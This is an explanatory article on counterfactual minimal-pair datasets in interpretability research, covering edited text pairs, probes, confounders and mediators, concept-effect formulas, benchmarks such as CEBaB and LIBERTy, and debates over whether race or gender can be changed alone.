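# Counterfactual minimal-pair datasets: defining a concept by editing one attribute of an input

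## Concept labels, correlations and edited pairs

A counterfactual minimal-pair dataset pairs each original input for a neural network, usually a short text, with a revision that differs from it in one respect. For instance, it might pair a restaurant review that praises the food with a version that criticizes the food but is otherwise the same. Researchers use these datasets to study whether a network represents a human concept and how much the concept affects the network's output. They also train classifiers on them, hoping the classifiers will rely less on accidental correlations in the data.

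A *concept* here is a property that people can name and that an input may or may not have, such as positive sentiment about food. An *edited pair*, also called a minimal pair or a counterfactual pair, consists of an original input and a revision meant to differ from it in only one concept. Researchers more commonly label inputs without editing them.

### Labels and what comes along with them

A network turns an input into long lists of unlabeled numbers, called activations. To test whether they encode a concept such as sentiment about food, a researcher has to define the concept, usually with examples of inputs that have it and inputs that don't. The standard tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space, a *concept vector*, which researchers take to represent the concept.

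A probe learns what a concept means only from the examples it is given. If another property separates the two groups of examples equally well, the probe may learn that property instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a part-of-speech probe that succeeds by detecting how common a word is. The survey also warns that later layers of the network may never use the property a probe detects.

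Most examples come from people labelling existing texts, such as marking a film review as favourable or unfavourable. Such a mark is a *correlational label*. It records that the concept is present in an unedited text, which also contains other features that tend to occur with the concept in that collection.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers to predict whether an IMDb film review was favourable, then looked at which words carried the most weight. "Romantic" counted towards a positive verdict and "horror" towards a negative one. Some of the other heavily weighted words had even less to do with quality, such as "my" and "both" on the positive side and "minutes" and "script" on the negative.

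Suppose a collection of film reviews covers only horror films and romances, and three quarters of the horror reviews are negative while three quarters of the romance reviews are positive. A classifier that uses genre and ignores the reviewer's verdict will score 75%, and a probe can reach the same score by finding genre in the activations. Genre is then a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the available data but does not make the label correct. Collecting more reviews from the same source doesn't help, because genre and sentiment are correlated in the new reviews too.

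### Confounders, interventions and mediators

Kaushik and colleagues point out that the standard concepts of statistical learning can't be used to distinguish spurious features from genuine ones when both are predictive. Causal terms make this distinction possible, and the rest of the subject depends on three of them.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical online forum where each post has a male or a female icon. Suppose male is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that attract more likes. Posts with the female icon will then get more likes even if no reader cares about the icon. Experience is a *confounder* because it influences both the icon and the quality of the post, making them correlate without either causing the other. An *intervention* sets a factor from outside instead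 of only observing it. The forum could intervene by assigning each post's icon by coin flip, so that the icon would no longer depend on the user's experience.

Their other example suits text classifiers better. Its causal diagram has four variables: the hospital, the diagnosis, the physician's written note, and a program's prediction of the diagnosis from the note. Arrows run to the note from the diagnosis, because the physician records the clinical facts, and from the hospital, because each site has its own boilerplate and formatting. Another arrow runs from the note to the prediction. A dotted line links the hospital and the diagnosis, which are correlated because some sites see more of the condition than others. Formatting therefore predicts the diagnosis, and a program that has learned to use it will do worse at a hospital it has no records from. The useful experiment would change the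 hospital, hold the diagnosis fixed, and check whether the prediction changes.

A *mediator* lies on the path from a cause to its effect and carries part of that effect. For example, social class may shape a CV partly through education, since someone from a different background might have gone to a different school. An editor who changes the class background of a CV could defensibly change the school too or keep it. So the *concept effect*, the change in a model's output when a concept changes, has a definite value only once people have agreed what else stays fixed.

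*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) puts the average version of this into a formula for image classifiers:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I, E is an average over images, and do(C = 1) means that an intervention has made the concept C present. Without the two "do"s, the formula is the average output on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it, which is what correlational labels give. Confounders can make the two quantities differ.

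Causal inference is normally limited because nobody can observe the same case both ways. A patient's note, for example, comes from only one hospital. Studies of neural networks avoid half of this problem, because anyone with access to a trained network can run it on as many versions of a text as they like, but they still need the other version of the text. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls that version the textual counterfactual and the network's output on it the prediction counterfactual. Nearly all the difficulty is in writing the textual counterfactual, because getting the prediction then takes only one run of the model.

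### One pair, word by word

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) is a benchmark of restaurant reviews with labels for four aspects of the meal and an overall rating out of five. The paper illustrates its method with a seven-word toy review.

| Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | positive | positive | negative | not mentioned | 4 |
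| "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." | negative | positive | negative | not mentioned | 2 |

The edit is meant to change one concept, called the *target attribute*. Here it is sentiment about food, which goes from positive to negative. The decor is still excellent, the waiter is still rude, and neither version mentions noise. The overall rating drops from 4 to 2, but this is a result of the worse food, not a flaw in the edit. A researcher can run a rating model on both texts and subtract one output from the other to get the concept effect for this one review.

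In the original, "excellent" describes both the lobster and the decor, so replacing only that word with "terrible" would have changed two concepts. To preserve the opinion of the decor, the editor dropped "and" and gave the decor its own adjective. An edited pair needs the smallest change in meaning, which is not always the smallest change in wording. Any difference beyond the target attribute is an *off-target change*. Some off-target changes are serious, such as a reversed opinion of the decor. Others look trivial, such as a corrected spelling or a longer sentence, but a network may respond to those too.

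Pairs like this almost never turn up in collected data, because diners don't write two versions of the same review. The closest substitute is another real review that criticizes the food but matches the original on everything else. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods for language, lists this kind of matching as an alternative that takes fewer resources than generating new text. Two unedited inputs chosen this way form a *matched pair*. They match only on the concepts that somebody measured, so one may be about a steakhouse and the other about a noodle bar.

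### Where the idea came from

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. "Pin" and "bin" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English treats "p" and "b" as separate units. Grammarians compare whole sentences in the same way, and researchers have borrowed their method to test language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to strings of words. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and the test is which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Length and vocabulary also affect a sentence's probability, so the two sentences in a pair use the same number of entries from the dataset's vocabulary list and differ in at most one.

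A program filled in the templates and sometimes produced nonsense, such as someone running around some glaciers. Warstadt and colleagues accepted this because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the flaw does not affect the comparison. One advantage of pairs over labels is that flaws shared by both versions do little harm, though flaws that only the revision has still cause problems.

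Grammatical pairs contrast a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, had already used pairs in which both sentences are correct but differ in a social concept, such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". They gave both to coreference models, which work out which words refer to the same person, and measured bias as the average difference in score. They also used the swap in training, adding a copy of every training example with the gendered words exchanged and the correct answer unchanged. On one coreference model, the bias measure fell by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, and accuracy stayed level.

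Swapping gender by rule works because English has something close to a list of gendered words. *It's All in the Name* (2019) puts the list at 124 word pairs. Lu and colleagues still needed exceptions, because "queen" must not become "king" when the text is about Queen Elizabeth, and "her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others. The rules also ignore what a sentence means, so they can turn "she gave birth" into "he gave birth", an example cited in the literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019). There is no such word list for a concept like disappointment with a film.

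Kaushik and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to revise film reviews until the opposite verdict was correct. Training data that combines the originals with such revisions is called *counterfactually augmented data*. Lu and colleagues gave their method a similar name, "counterfactual data augmentation", but their gender swaps keep the correct answer the same and so teach a classifier to ignore the difference, whereas the revised reviews teach it to attend to the difference because the correct answer changes.

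Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed much the same kind of edit for test data, made by experts. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) treats contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data as one idea with different theoretical backing, the former based on the boundary between a classifier's categories and the latter on causality. In CEBaB, editors then changed the separate concepts behind an overall verdict instead of the verdict itself. Toker and colleagues replace the human editor with an explicit causal model. They change a concept in that model, and a language model rewrites the text based on everything that follows from the change, producing a *structural counterfactual*.

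### Three things called "counterfactual"

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* points out that this literature uses the word "counterfactual" in different senses. The confusion matters because an edit can count as counterfactual in one sense but not in another.

An edit may change a concept, as in the lobster review and the he/she sentences, and whether it succeeded depends on what the text now expresses. An edit may instead be meant to change the correct label for a task, as in contrast sets and Kaushik's film reviews. The two often coincide. If the task is to judge sentiment, an edit that changes the sentiment also changes the correct label. But changing the gender in a he/she sentence doesn't change the correct answer about who was late.

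The remaining meaning concerns only what a particular trained model outputs. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines a counterfactual example as one that changes as few words as possible to switch the model's prediction to a chosen class, and traces the idea to work on explaining decisions about tabular data. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) illustrates the search for such an edit with an invented case in which a model is 95% confident that "we never feel anything for these characters" is negative. After two rounds of word replacement, the text reads "we can feel anything for these animals", and the model's confidence that it is negative has fallen to 1%. The model's prediction has flipped, although few readers would consider the new sentence positive.

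Under that survey's definition, the correct label should change along with the model's prediction. An edit that fools the model without changing the correct label is an adversarial example. The formal definition in the 2024 survey has no such condition, so taken literally it would include a typo that flips the prediction. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets.

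Edits that merely change a network's prediction can help explain its decision, but they can't define a concept for examining that network, because the definition would come from the network itself. The following discussion therefore covers edits that change a concept or the correct label.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists versions of two questions about edited pairs among the field's unsolved problems. The first is whether defining a concept by edits is better than defining it by labels at separating what a network uses from what merely correlates with it. Labels take little work and can be applied to text that people actually wrote, so edited pairs need some advantage to justify the extra effort. The second is whether a person or a language model can make the edits at all, for example by changing what a text says about the food without changing what it says about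 the waiter, and do so thousands of times.

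## Defining a concept by what an edit changes

An edit can define a concept only if "everything else stays the same" has a definite meaning. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, supply a notation for it. They study reward models, which are networks that score the answers of language models, usually to help train them. They want to know how much a score depends on an attribute such as sentiment or helpfulness, and they write a text as

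Y = Y(W, Z, ξ)

W is the target attribute, which equals 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't. Z stands for attributes that the edit never touches, such as topic or language, and ξ (xi) stands for attributes that it may disturb, such as grammar or spelling. The ideal pair is the texts Y(1, Z, ξ) and Y(0, Z, ξ), which differ only in W. A real editor who changes W usually changes ξ slightly too.

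Whether a property belongs in Z or ξ depends on the editor. For example, spelling belongs in ξ if the editor is a person who corrects typos without thinking about it, but in Z if the editor is a program that swaps one word and copies the rest.

### Two averages that look alike

Let R(Y) be the score of a text, and write Y(1) and Y(0) for the two members of an ideal pair. In this notation, the average concept effect of W is:

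E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Correlational labels give this instead:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

Both texts in a pair have the same Z and ξ, whereas the two labelled groups may differ in them.

A hypothetical scorer starts every text at 5 points, deducts 2 if it has typos, and ignores sentiment. If 80% of negative texts and 20% of positive texts have typos, positive texts average 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.6 points and negative texts average 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Comparing these averages makes positive sentiment appear to be worth 1.2 points. Perfect pairs give the correct value of 0, because both versions of a text score 3 if it has typos and 5 if it doesn't.

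Goyal, Feder and colleagues, who introduced the causal concept effect in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced the same discrepancy with a trained network. Each image contained one bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour. When the researchers recoloured the bars without changing their position or width, the network's predictions stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. They also tried TCAV, which tests how sensitive a network is to a concept vector. It scored the importance of colour at 1.0, compared with 0 when the two colours were equally common in both classes.

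### One text, many texts, and the direction of the edit

The formulas so far are averages. Abraham and colleagues, who built CEBaB, start from a single review. They write u for the state of affairs behind it, which is roughly one diner's experience of one meal, and define the individual causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

E[f(x) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_original)

Here f is the network's output. The first term averages over all the reviews that might have come out of this meal if, say, the food had been bad. Nobody has those reviews, so Abraham and colleagues use an empirical version that puts one edited review in their place:

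f(x_edited) − f(x_original)

The difference in a model's output between the two texts of a single pair is easy to compute, but it partly reflects quirks of one editor's phrasing. Averaging the differences over all pairs that make the same change gives an estimate of the causal concept effect for the whole dataset. This evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove the effect of a habit that all the editors share.

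The average also depends on which texts the editors started from. Reber and colleagues separately measure the effect of removing the attribute from texts that had it and the effect of adding it to texts that lacked it. On real reward models, the two effects could differ substantially.

A small change to the typo example shows how that happens. The scorer now gives 5 points to a positive text without typos, 4 to a negative text without typos, and 3 to any text with typos. Sentiment therefore changes the score by one point, but only in texts without typos. Turning the positive texts negative lowers their scores by 0.8 points on average, because 80% of them have no typos. Turning the negative texts positive raises their scores by only 0.2. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall effect is 0.5, whereas comparing the average scores of texts labeled positive and negative would give 1.4.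 A dataset whose editors only turned positive texts negative would give 0.8, which is correct for those texts but too high for the whole collection.

### A difference is not a threshold

An edited pair shows which of two texts has more of something, but not how much a text needs to have the concept at all. For example, "good lobster" and "excellent lobster" form a usable pair for positive sentiment about food, even though both texts are positive. A correlational label classifies a single text as having the concept or not, but doesn't show what edit would change that classification.

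The distinction also applies to a network's activations. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two properties that are often confused. A concept is linearly separable if a linear classifier can tell its values apart. It is directionally linear if, for any two values a and b, changing only the value from a to b always shifts the activation in the same direction. According to the paper, a concept can be linearly separable without having a consistent direction. Labels are enough to test separability, but directional linearity is defined using pairs.

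*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work in which Park and colleagues started from pairs and asked whether the differences lie in a shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector to the activations changes it. They showed that a suitable choice of inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles, unifies the three. Without such a result, a direction along which edits move the activations may not also indicate whether an unedited text has the concept.

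Anyone who wants to know whether a concept is present in a text therefore also needs labels for individual texts. CEBaB includes these alongside its edited pairs. Annotators read every original and edited text and marked each aspect as positive, negative or not expressed.

### Reversing a concept and removing it

Each aspect has three possible values, so "changing the food" can mean turning praise of the food into criticism or deleting it. CEBaB's lobster review, whose original version has an overall rating of 4, illustrates both kinds of edit.

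| Edit | Resulting text | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Food reversed | "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." | 2 |
| Food removed | "Excellent decor, but rude waiter." | 3 |
| Ambiance reversed | "Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter." | 3 |
| Ambiance removed | "Excellent lobster, but rude waiter." | 3 |
| Service reversed | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | 5 |
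| Service removed | "Excellent lobster and decor." | 5 |

These toy ratings show that the choice between reversals and removals can change a conclusion. In this review, food matters twice as much as ambiance when measured by reversals (2 points against 1), but the two matter equally when measured by removals.

The notation W = 1 and W = 0 doesn't show whether an edit removes a concept or reverses it. For Goyal and colleagues, 0 usually means that the concept is absent, as when someone edits a car out of a street scene. For a film review, 0 usually means a negative opinion. Neither meaning is correct in general. Removing opinions about food helps test whether a network uses them at all, while reversing them helps measure how far a bad meal lowers the predicted rating. Removal also shortens the text and leaves it with one fewer topic, and a network may respond to those changes.

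Some texts don't express the concept at all, and a two-valued W cannot represent them. Reber and colleagues found this problem in a collection of chatbot conversations. One answer was a neutral question about whether the user wanted folded clothes to be the same size or perfectly square, but it was labeled 0, for negative sentiment. Rewriting it to be positive and then back to negative produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues now read samples to look for such cases, and use only datasets where the attribute makes sense for every text.

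### Can the concept change alone?

The definition assumes that every text Y(1, Z, ξ) has a counterpart Y(0, Z, ξ). Goyal and colleagues state this assumption and say that it might fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, an editor can't add "night" to a photograph and keep "day".

Text poses a more basic difficulty. Someone can recolour a bar in an image without changing any other property, but changing a review's sentiment requires changing its words. If the exact wording counted as part of Z or ξ, no ideal pair would exist for sentiment or almost any other concept. "Everything else" therefore has to mean every other attribute that people care to name, and that list is never complete.

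Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if the output is well defined for every combination of their values, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains. Gender and language are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Helpfulness and correctness are harder to separate, because an answer can hardly become wrong and remain as helpful as before. The dataset's designers must then decide whether an edit to helpfulness may also change correctness, which depends on whether correctness is a confounder or a mediator.

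### Does the instruction fix the meaning?

Suppose a researcher asks for a rewrite that makes an answer "more helpful". The editor could add an example, correct a mistake, cut a digression or move the conclusion to the top. A reward model may score each edit differently, so "the effect of helpfulness" has no single value.

Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, discusses this problem in epidemiology under the name of consistency, one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and James Robins, illustrates it with an imaginary patient called Zeus. In one universe, Zeus gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40 because he exercises less, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another, he gains the same 20 kilograms by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. So nobody can say what 20 extra kilograms would do to Zeus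 without specifying how he gains them, and the answer then describes the effect of eating more or exercising less rather than the effect of weight.

*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the argument to edited prompts. The replaced words are known, and replacing a single gendered word can even be a well-defined treatment. But it is unclear what else the replacement changes in how the model processes the prompt, since word statistics and syntactic relations shift along with the intended attribute.

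Another example in the textbook is closer to a network's situation. In a hypothetical study of whether obesity reduces applicants' chances of getting a job interview, employers see only a CV and a photograph. The treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, and its biological causes may be irrelevant. A network likewise receives only the text, so it makes no difference why an imaginary diner disliked the lobster. This removes one source of vagueness, but an edit that makes an answer "more helpful" can still be vague, because the network receives every example, correction and apology the editor used.

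Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable but argue that a written instruction at least makes the chosen definition explicit. They compare a bare request for a more helpful response with one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer version excludes edits that only cut or rearrange. It arguably measures informativeness instead of helpfulness, but anyone can see that from the wording. They say that finding a good instruction in practice takes several rounds of generating rewrites, reading them and rewording the instruction.

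*VoirDire* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other texts, specifies for each kind of edit the attribute and the part of the input to modify, the rule for modifying it, and the constraints a rewrite must meet before the researchers accept the pair. For concision, the instruction is to "Remove redundancy and filler only" and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. A reader who thinks that concise writing also drops minor facts can see exactly where they disagree with this definition.

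Hernán and Robins ask researchers to describe an intervention in enough detail that "no meaningful vagueness remains". A study of exercise needn't say whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though Hernán and Robins admit that later research might prove the experts wrong. *Compared to What?* lists three responses from the literature on causal inference. Researchers can refine the intervention until the remaining variation doesn't matter, vary the wording systematically and check that the effect is stable, or establish conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. Checking stability is much easier with a network than with patients, because the researcher can run the same network on ten different "more helpful" versions of one answer.

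VanderWeele (2018) defines an intervention as well defined, for a particular outcome and population, if each individual has a unique outcome under it, or a unique probability distribution of outcomes. "Make it more helpful" doesn't meet the stricter condition of a unique outcome, because many rewrites fit the instruction. It can meet the looser condition if the researcher also specifies which language model does the editing, because a given model with a given instruction produces a definite distribution of rewrites. The effect is then the effect of that model carrying out that instruction, and "helpfulness" is a convenient name for it.

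Some theorists reject the demand altogether. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl argues that in structural causal models, which describe each variable by an equation, manipulations are only a convenient way of discovering causal relations that exist regardless. On this view, helpfulness can affect a score even if nobody can say how to change helpfulness. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* covers the dispute from a philosophical perspective, and its author doubts that a rigorous definition will ever settle it.

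Pearl may well be right about causation, but someone still has to choose the actual texts in a dataset. Toker and colleagues use an explicit causal model. They hold all the random inputs fixed, including the sampled template and persona that guide the writing, and run the language model without randomness, so each change of concept leads to exactly one text. The counterfactual is then fully specified, but someone still had to choose the equations, the templates and the language model.

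### Do different editors change the same thing?

A clear instruction doesn't guarantee a uniform edit. Hernán and Robins describe two imaginary surgical trials with identical populations and the same protocol, which doesn't specify which surgeon should treat which patient. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the organizers assign surgeons without regard to risk, so inexperienced surgeons operate on many high-risk patients, and the death rate is far from zero. Both trials randomized their patients properly, but their results differ because "surgery" included a different way of matching surgeons to patients in each.

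Editors can differ in the same way, and so can one editor on different texts. Reber and colleagues print several film reviews that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote from negative to positive. One reviewer had called a film the worst movie and said he gave it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. The rewrite calls it the best movie but keeps the 2. Another reviewer had called a film ridiculous and attacked the people who praised its acting. In the rewrite, the film is amazing and the same people say the acting is terrible. Both edits are defensible readings of "sentiment", but the first left the reviewer's own score unchanged, while the second reversed even other people's opinions. A scorer that relies heavily on numerical ratings would respond to them differently.

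The measured effect depends on the mix of editors and texts as well as on the instruction. Two groups that use the same instruction may report different effects for the same network because their edits differ. Having several editors revise the same original would show how much of the variation comes from the editors.

### Is the definition circular?

Defining "sentiment" by the edits that reverse it is circular as an explanation of the word, because an editor must already know what sentiment is to reverse it in a review. Someone who lacked the concept would not learn it by being told to make such edits.

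That matters less for studying networks. People can recognize and change sentiment without being able to write down a formula for it, and the pairs they edit are examples on which anyone can run a network. Correlational labels depend on the same ability, because an annotator who marks a review as positive has to know what "positive" means. An editor also controls the rest of the text.

Editing a text to change only one concept is harder than labelling it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, such as its tense or topic. To estimate the concept from a network's activations, they train a linear classifier on pairs that differ only in that variable, and they use the result as a standard for judging methods that work without labels. They describe such pairs as hard to construct even for human annotators, and they took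 the 27 in their evaluation from earlier work. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that pairs of single words, such as "male" and "female", are available for some concepts, but no particular pair of words stands for truthfulness. Someone has to write whole texts that differ in truthfulness, and decide what truthfulness means while writing them.

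The circularity becomes a real problem if the network under study also writes the edits, because the concept is then whatever that network associates with the word in the instruction. A separate editor avoids this, although if both are language models, they may share some associations.

Reber and colleagues note that the quality of a counterfactual has no ground truth and that judging it is ultimately subjective, though they find it fairly easy to do by reading. Other people's judgments are still useful evidence. If readers who don't know the instruction label both versions of the lobster review, and their labels for the two versions differ only on the food, then the editor and the readers share a concept. They may still all have missed an off-target change.

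## What must stay fixed when a concept is changed

Suppose an editor has to turn a woman's CV, which lists eight years of work experience, into a man's. The editor could change only the name and pronouns. But if gender influences careers in her field, so that a man otherwise in her position would have had ten years, then work experience is a mediator between gender and the hiring decision, and the editor could reasonably raise it to ten. Both edits hold "everything else" fixed, but the smaller edit fixes every word that doesn't reveal gender, while the larger one fixes only what gender doesn't influence.

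### Direct and total effects

Let f(g, m) be a hiring model's score for a CV that reveals gender g and describes career m, and let M(g) be the career this person would have had with gender g. Changing only the words that reveal gender gives the *direct effect*:

f(man, M(woman)) − f(woman, M(woman))

Changing the career as well gives the *total effect*:

f(man, M(man)) − f(woman, M(woman))

A hypothetical model awards 5 points for each year of experience and deducts 3 if the CV has a woman's name. A woman with eight years of experience scores 8 × 5 − 3 = 37. A man with her career scores 40, so the direct effect is 3. A man with ten years of experience scores 50, so the total effect is 13. If the model ignored names, the direct effect would be 0 but the total effect would still be 10.

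The direct effect shows whether the model scores a man and a woman with the same career differently, which is what someone needs to know when checking a screening model for bias against women's names. The total effect shows whether this applicant would have scored differently as a man, including because of any disadvantage she met before she wrote the CV. It is needed to study how existing inequality passes through the model into hiring decisions.

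The standard real example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses at length. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place. Within departments it vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. Judea Pearl's diagram of the case has one arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. Changing the sex on an application while keeping the department would probably have made little difference to the outcome, but also changing the department to one a man would have chosen could have made a large difference.

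Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain two versions of the direct effect. For the *controlled* direct effect, everyone applies to the same department, say mathematics, and only the sex on the form changes. For the *natural* direct effect, applicants choose their own departments before the sex on the form changes. The formula above is the natural version, because each woman keeps her own career. If mathematics favours men and history treats everyone alike, the controlled effect is positive for mathematics and zero for history, while the natural effect depends on how many people apply to each. Similarly, a dataset of edited CVs that all belong to engineers gives a direct effect for engineers only.

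A concept vector for gender is usually better built from the smaller edit, which changes gender and leaves attributes such as education fixed. If many of the men's versions also have a higher degree, the average difference in activations mixes gender with education, which edited pairs are meant to prevent.

Even the smaller edit leaves room for mediation inside the network, since reading "she" might change how much weight the model gives to eight years of experience. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of causal graph. One runs from concepts in the world to a text and then to a prediction, and the other runs from a text to the concepts a model detects in it and then to its prediction. Keeping the eight years on the CV blocks mediation in the world but not in the network, so an effect is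 direct only with respect to a particular graph.

### Attributes that come bundled

A first name can signal both race and social class. Suppose an editor changes a name from one that readers associate with white middle-class families to one they associate with Black working-class families, and the model's score falls. The model may be responding to race, class or both, and this pair can't show which. Class isn't a mediator here, because the name itself carries both signals. A better design uses several names for each combination of race and class, where such names exist, and compares names that signal the same class but different races. An editor could also state the applicant's race outright, but few people do that in a CV, and the model may respond differently to a stated race than to a name.

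Helpfulness and length cause a similar problem. Making an answer more helpful often means adding information, which makes it longer. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, the total effect of helpfulness includes the effect of the added length. To measure the direct effect, an editor has to equalize the lengths by cutting the more helpful answer or padding the other one. Cutting may remove something useful, and padding adds filler, so each introduces another change. One compromise is to compare the original with both a more helpful version and a version padded to match the helpful one's length. If padding raises the score as much as the helpful edit does, length is enough to explain the gain. If padding doesn't raise the score, the result is less clear, because a penalty for filler may have offset a gain from length.

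With diseases and symptoms, what an edit can do depends on the direction of causation. If a patient's forum post describes symptoms without naming the disease, an editor who changes the disease but holds every symptom fixed has nothing to change in the post, because the disease affects the text only through its symptoms. Deleting facial pain from a post by someone with sinusitis may change a model's diagnosis, but the person still has sinusitis. Some symptoms also define their disease, as high blood pressure defines hypertension, so an editor can't remove the symptom and keep the disease.

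Symptoms can influence each other too. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ask a language model to make one symptom weaker or stronger evidence for a disease. They accept the rewrite if at most one or two other concepts have changed, because some of those changes may be natural consequences of the edit. The rule is practical, but it doesn't distinguish natural consequences, such as a headache easing along with sensitivity to light, from accidental changes, such as a fever disappearing.

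Other edits are possible but produce a text that nobody would write. If an editor changes a 50-year-old applicant's age to 25 and keeps the 20 years of experience, the new CV describes someone who started work at five. The network will still produce a score, so the direct effect can be calculated. But the score may reflect the contradiction instead of the age, and it is weak evidence of how the network treats ordinary CVs. Reducing the experience to three years makes the CV plausible again, but the comparison then measures the total effect of age. A researcher who wants the direct effect can instead restrict the edits to ages that fit the career, such as 45 and 50, though the result will apply only to that range.

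### Whether race or gender can change alone

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the assumption, made in the examples so far, that gender is separate from a person's career. Causal diagrams depend on *modularity*, the condition that changing one causal link can, at least in principle, leave the others unchanged. In Pearl's diagram of Berkeley, this means that sex could stop influencing the choice of department without changing what sex is or how it influences admission.

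Their analogy is religion. Belief in papal infallibility and the resurrection of Christ, along with Sunday Mass, is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this relation *constitutive*. Being Catholic and believing in papal infallibility are related in this way, and neither causes the other as a thrown rock causes a window to break. It then makes little sense to ask for the direct effect of being Catholic apart from all Catholic beliefs and practices, because nothing recognizable as Catholicism remains.

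Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex and race work in the same way. Part of what it means to be a woman in a society is that people expect women to have certain careers and steer them towards those careers. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The rejection would be irrational and unkind, but not discrimination in the usual weighty sense, because earlobes have no social significance. If people started steering those with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would become discriminatory. They argue that the supposed "effects" of sex are therefore what make a decision based on sex wrong in a distinctive way, and that a method that removes them can't identify the wrong.

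The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland restrict causal claims to things an experimenter could manipulate, which makes race and sex awkward candidates for causes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour reject this restriction as merely practical, as Pearl also does for obesity. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defend causal claims about both attributes in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty isn't practical. An experimenter can remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, but what remains is no longer water, so its behaviour doesn't reveal what that atom contributed to water.

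The two sides disagree less about edited texts than they seem to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and watch what the decision-maker does. An editor can likewise change the name and pronouns on a CV. Both sides can accept the resulting difference in a network's score, but they disagree about whether to call it "the effect of gender". "The effect of gendered words, for CVs with these careers" is a safer description.

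Their argument also implies that words can change meaning even when an edit leaves them untouched. A degree in mathematics may not convey the same thing on a woman's CV as on a man's, because readers may find it more surprising on hers. A network trained on human writing could have learned that association. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) therefore asks researchers who use causal models of society to explain how their variables correspond to social categories and what their causal assumptions mean for those categories.

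### How LIBERTy fixes the background

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It is a benchmark for methods that explain how much a concept affects a model, and it consists of artificial texts whose causal assumptions are written out as equations. The CV dataset has eight concepts besides the hiring label. These two equations cover the part that matters for gender:

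Education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

Work experience = round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise)

Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, and work experience runs from 0 for 2–5 years to 2 for 11–25 years. The noise stands for everything about a person that the graph leaves out. Results outside the scale move to its nearest end. Gender has no arrow to the hiring label and acts only through education, which also influences work experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates.

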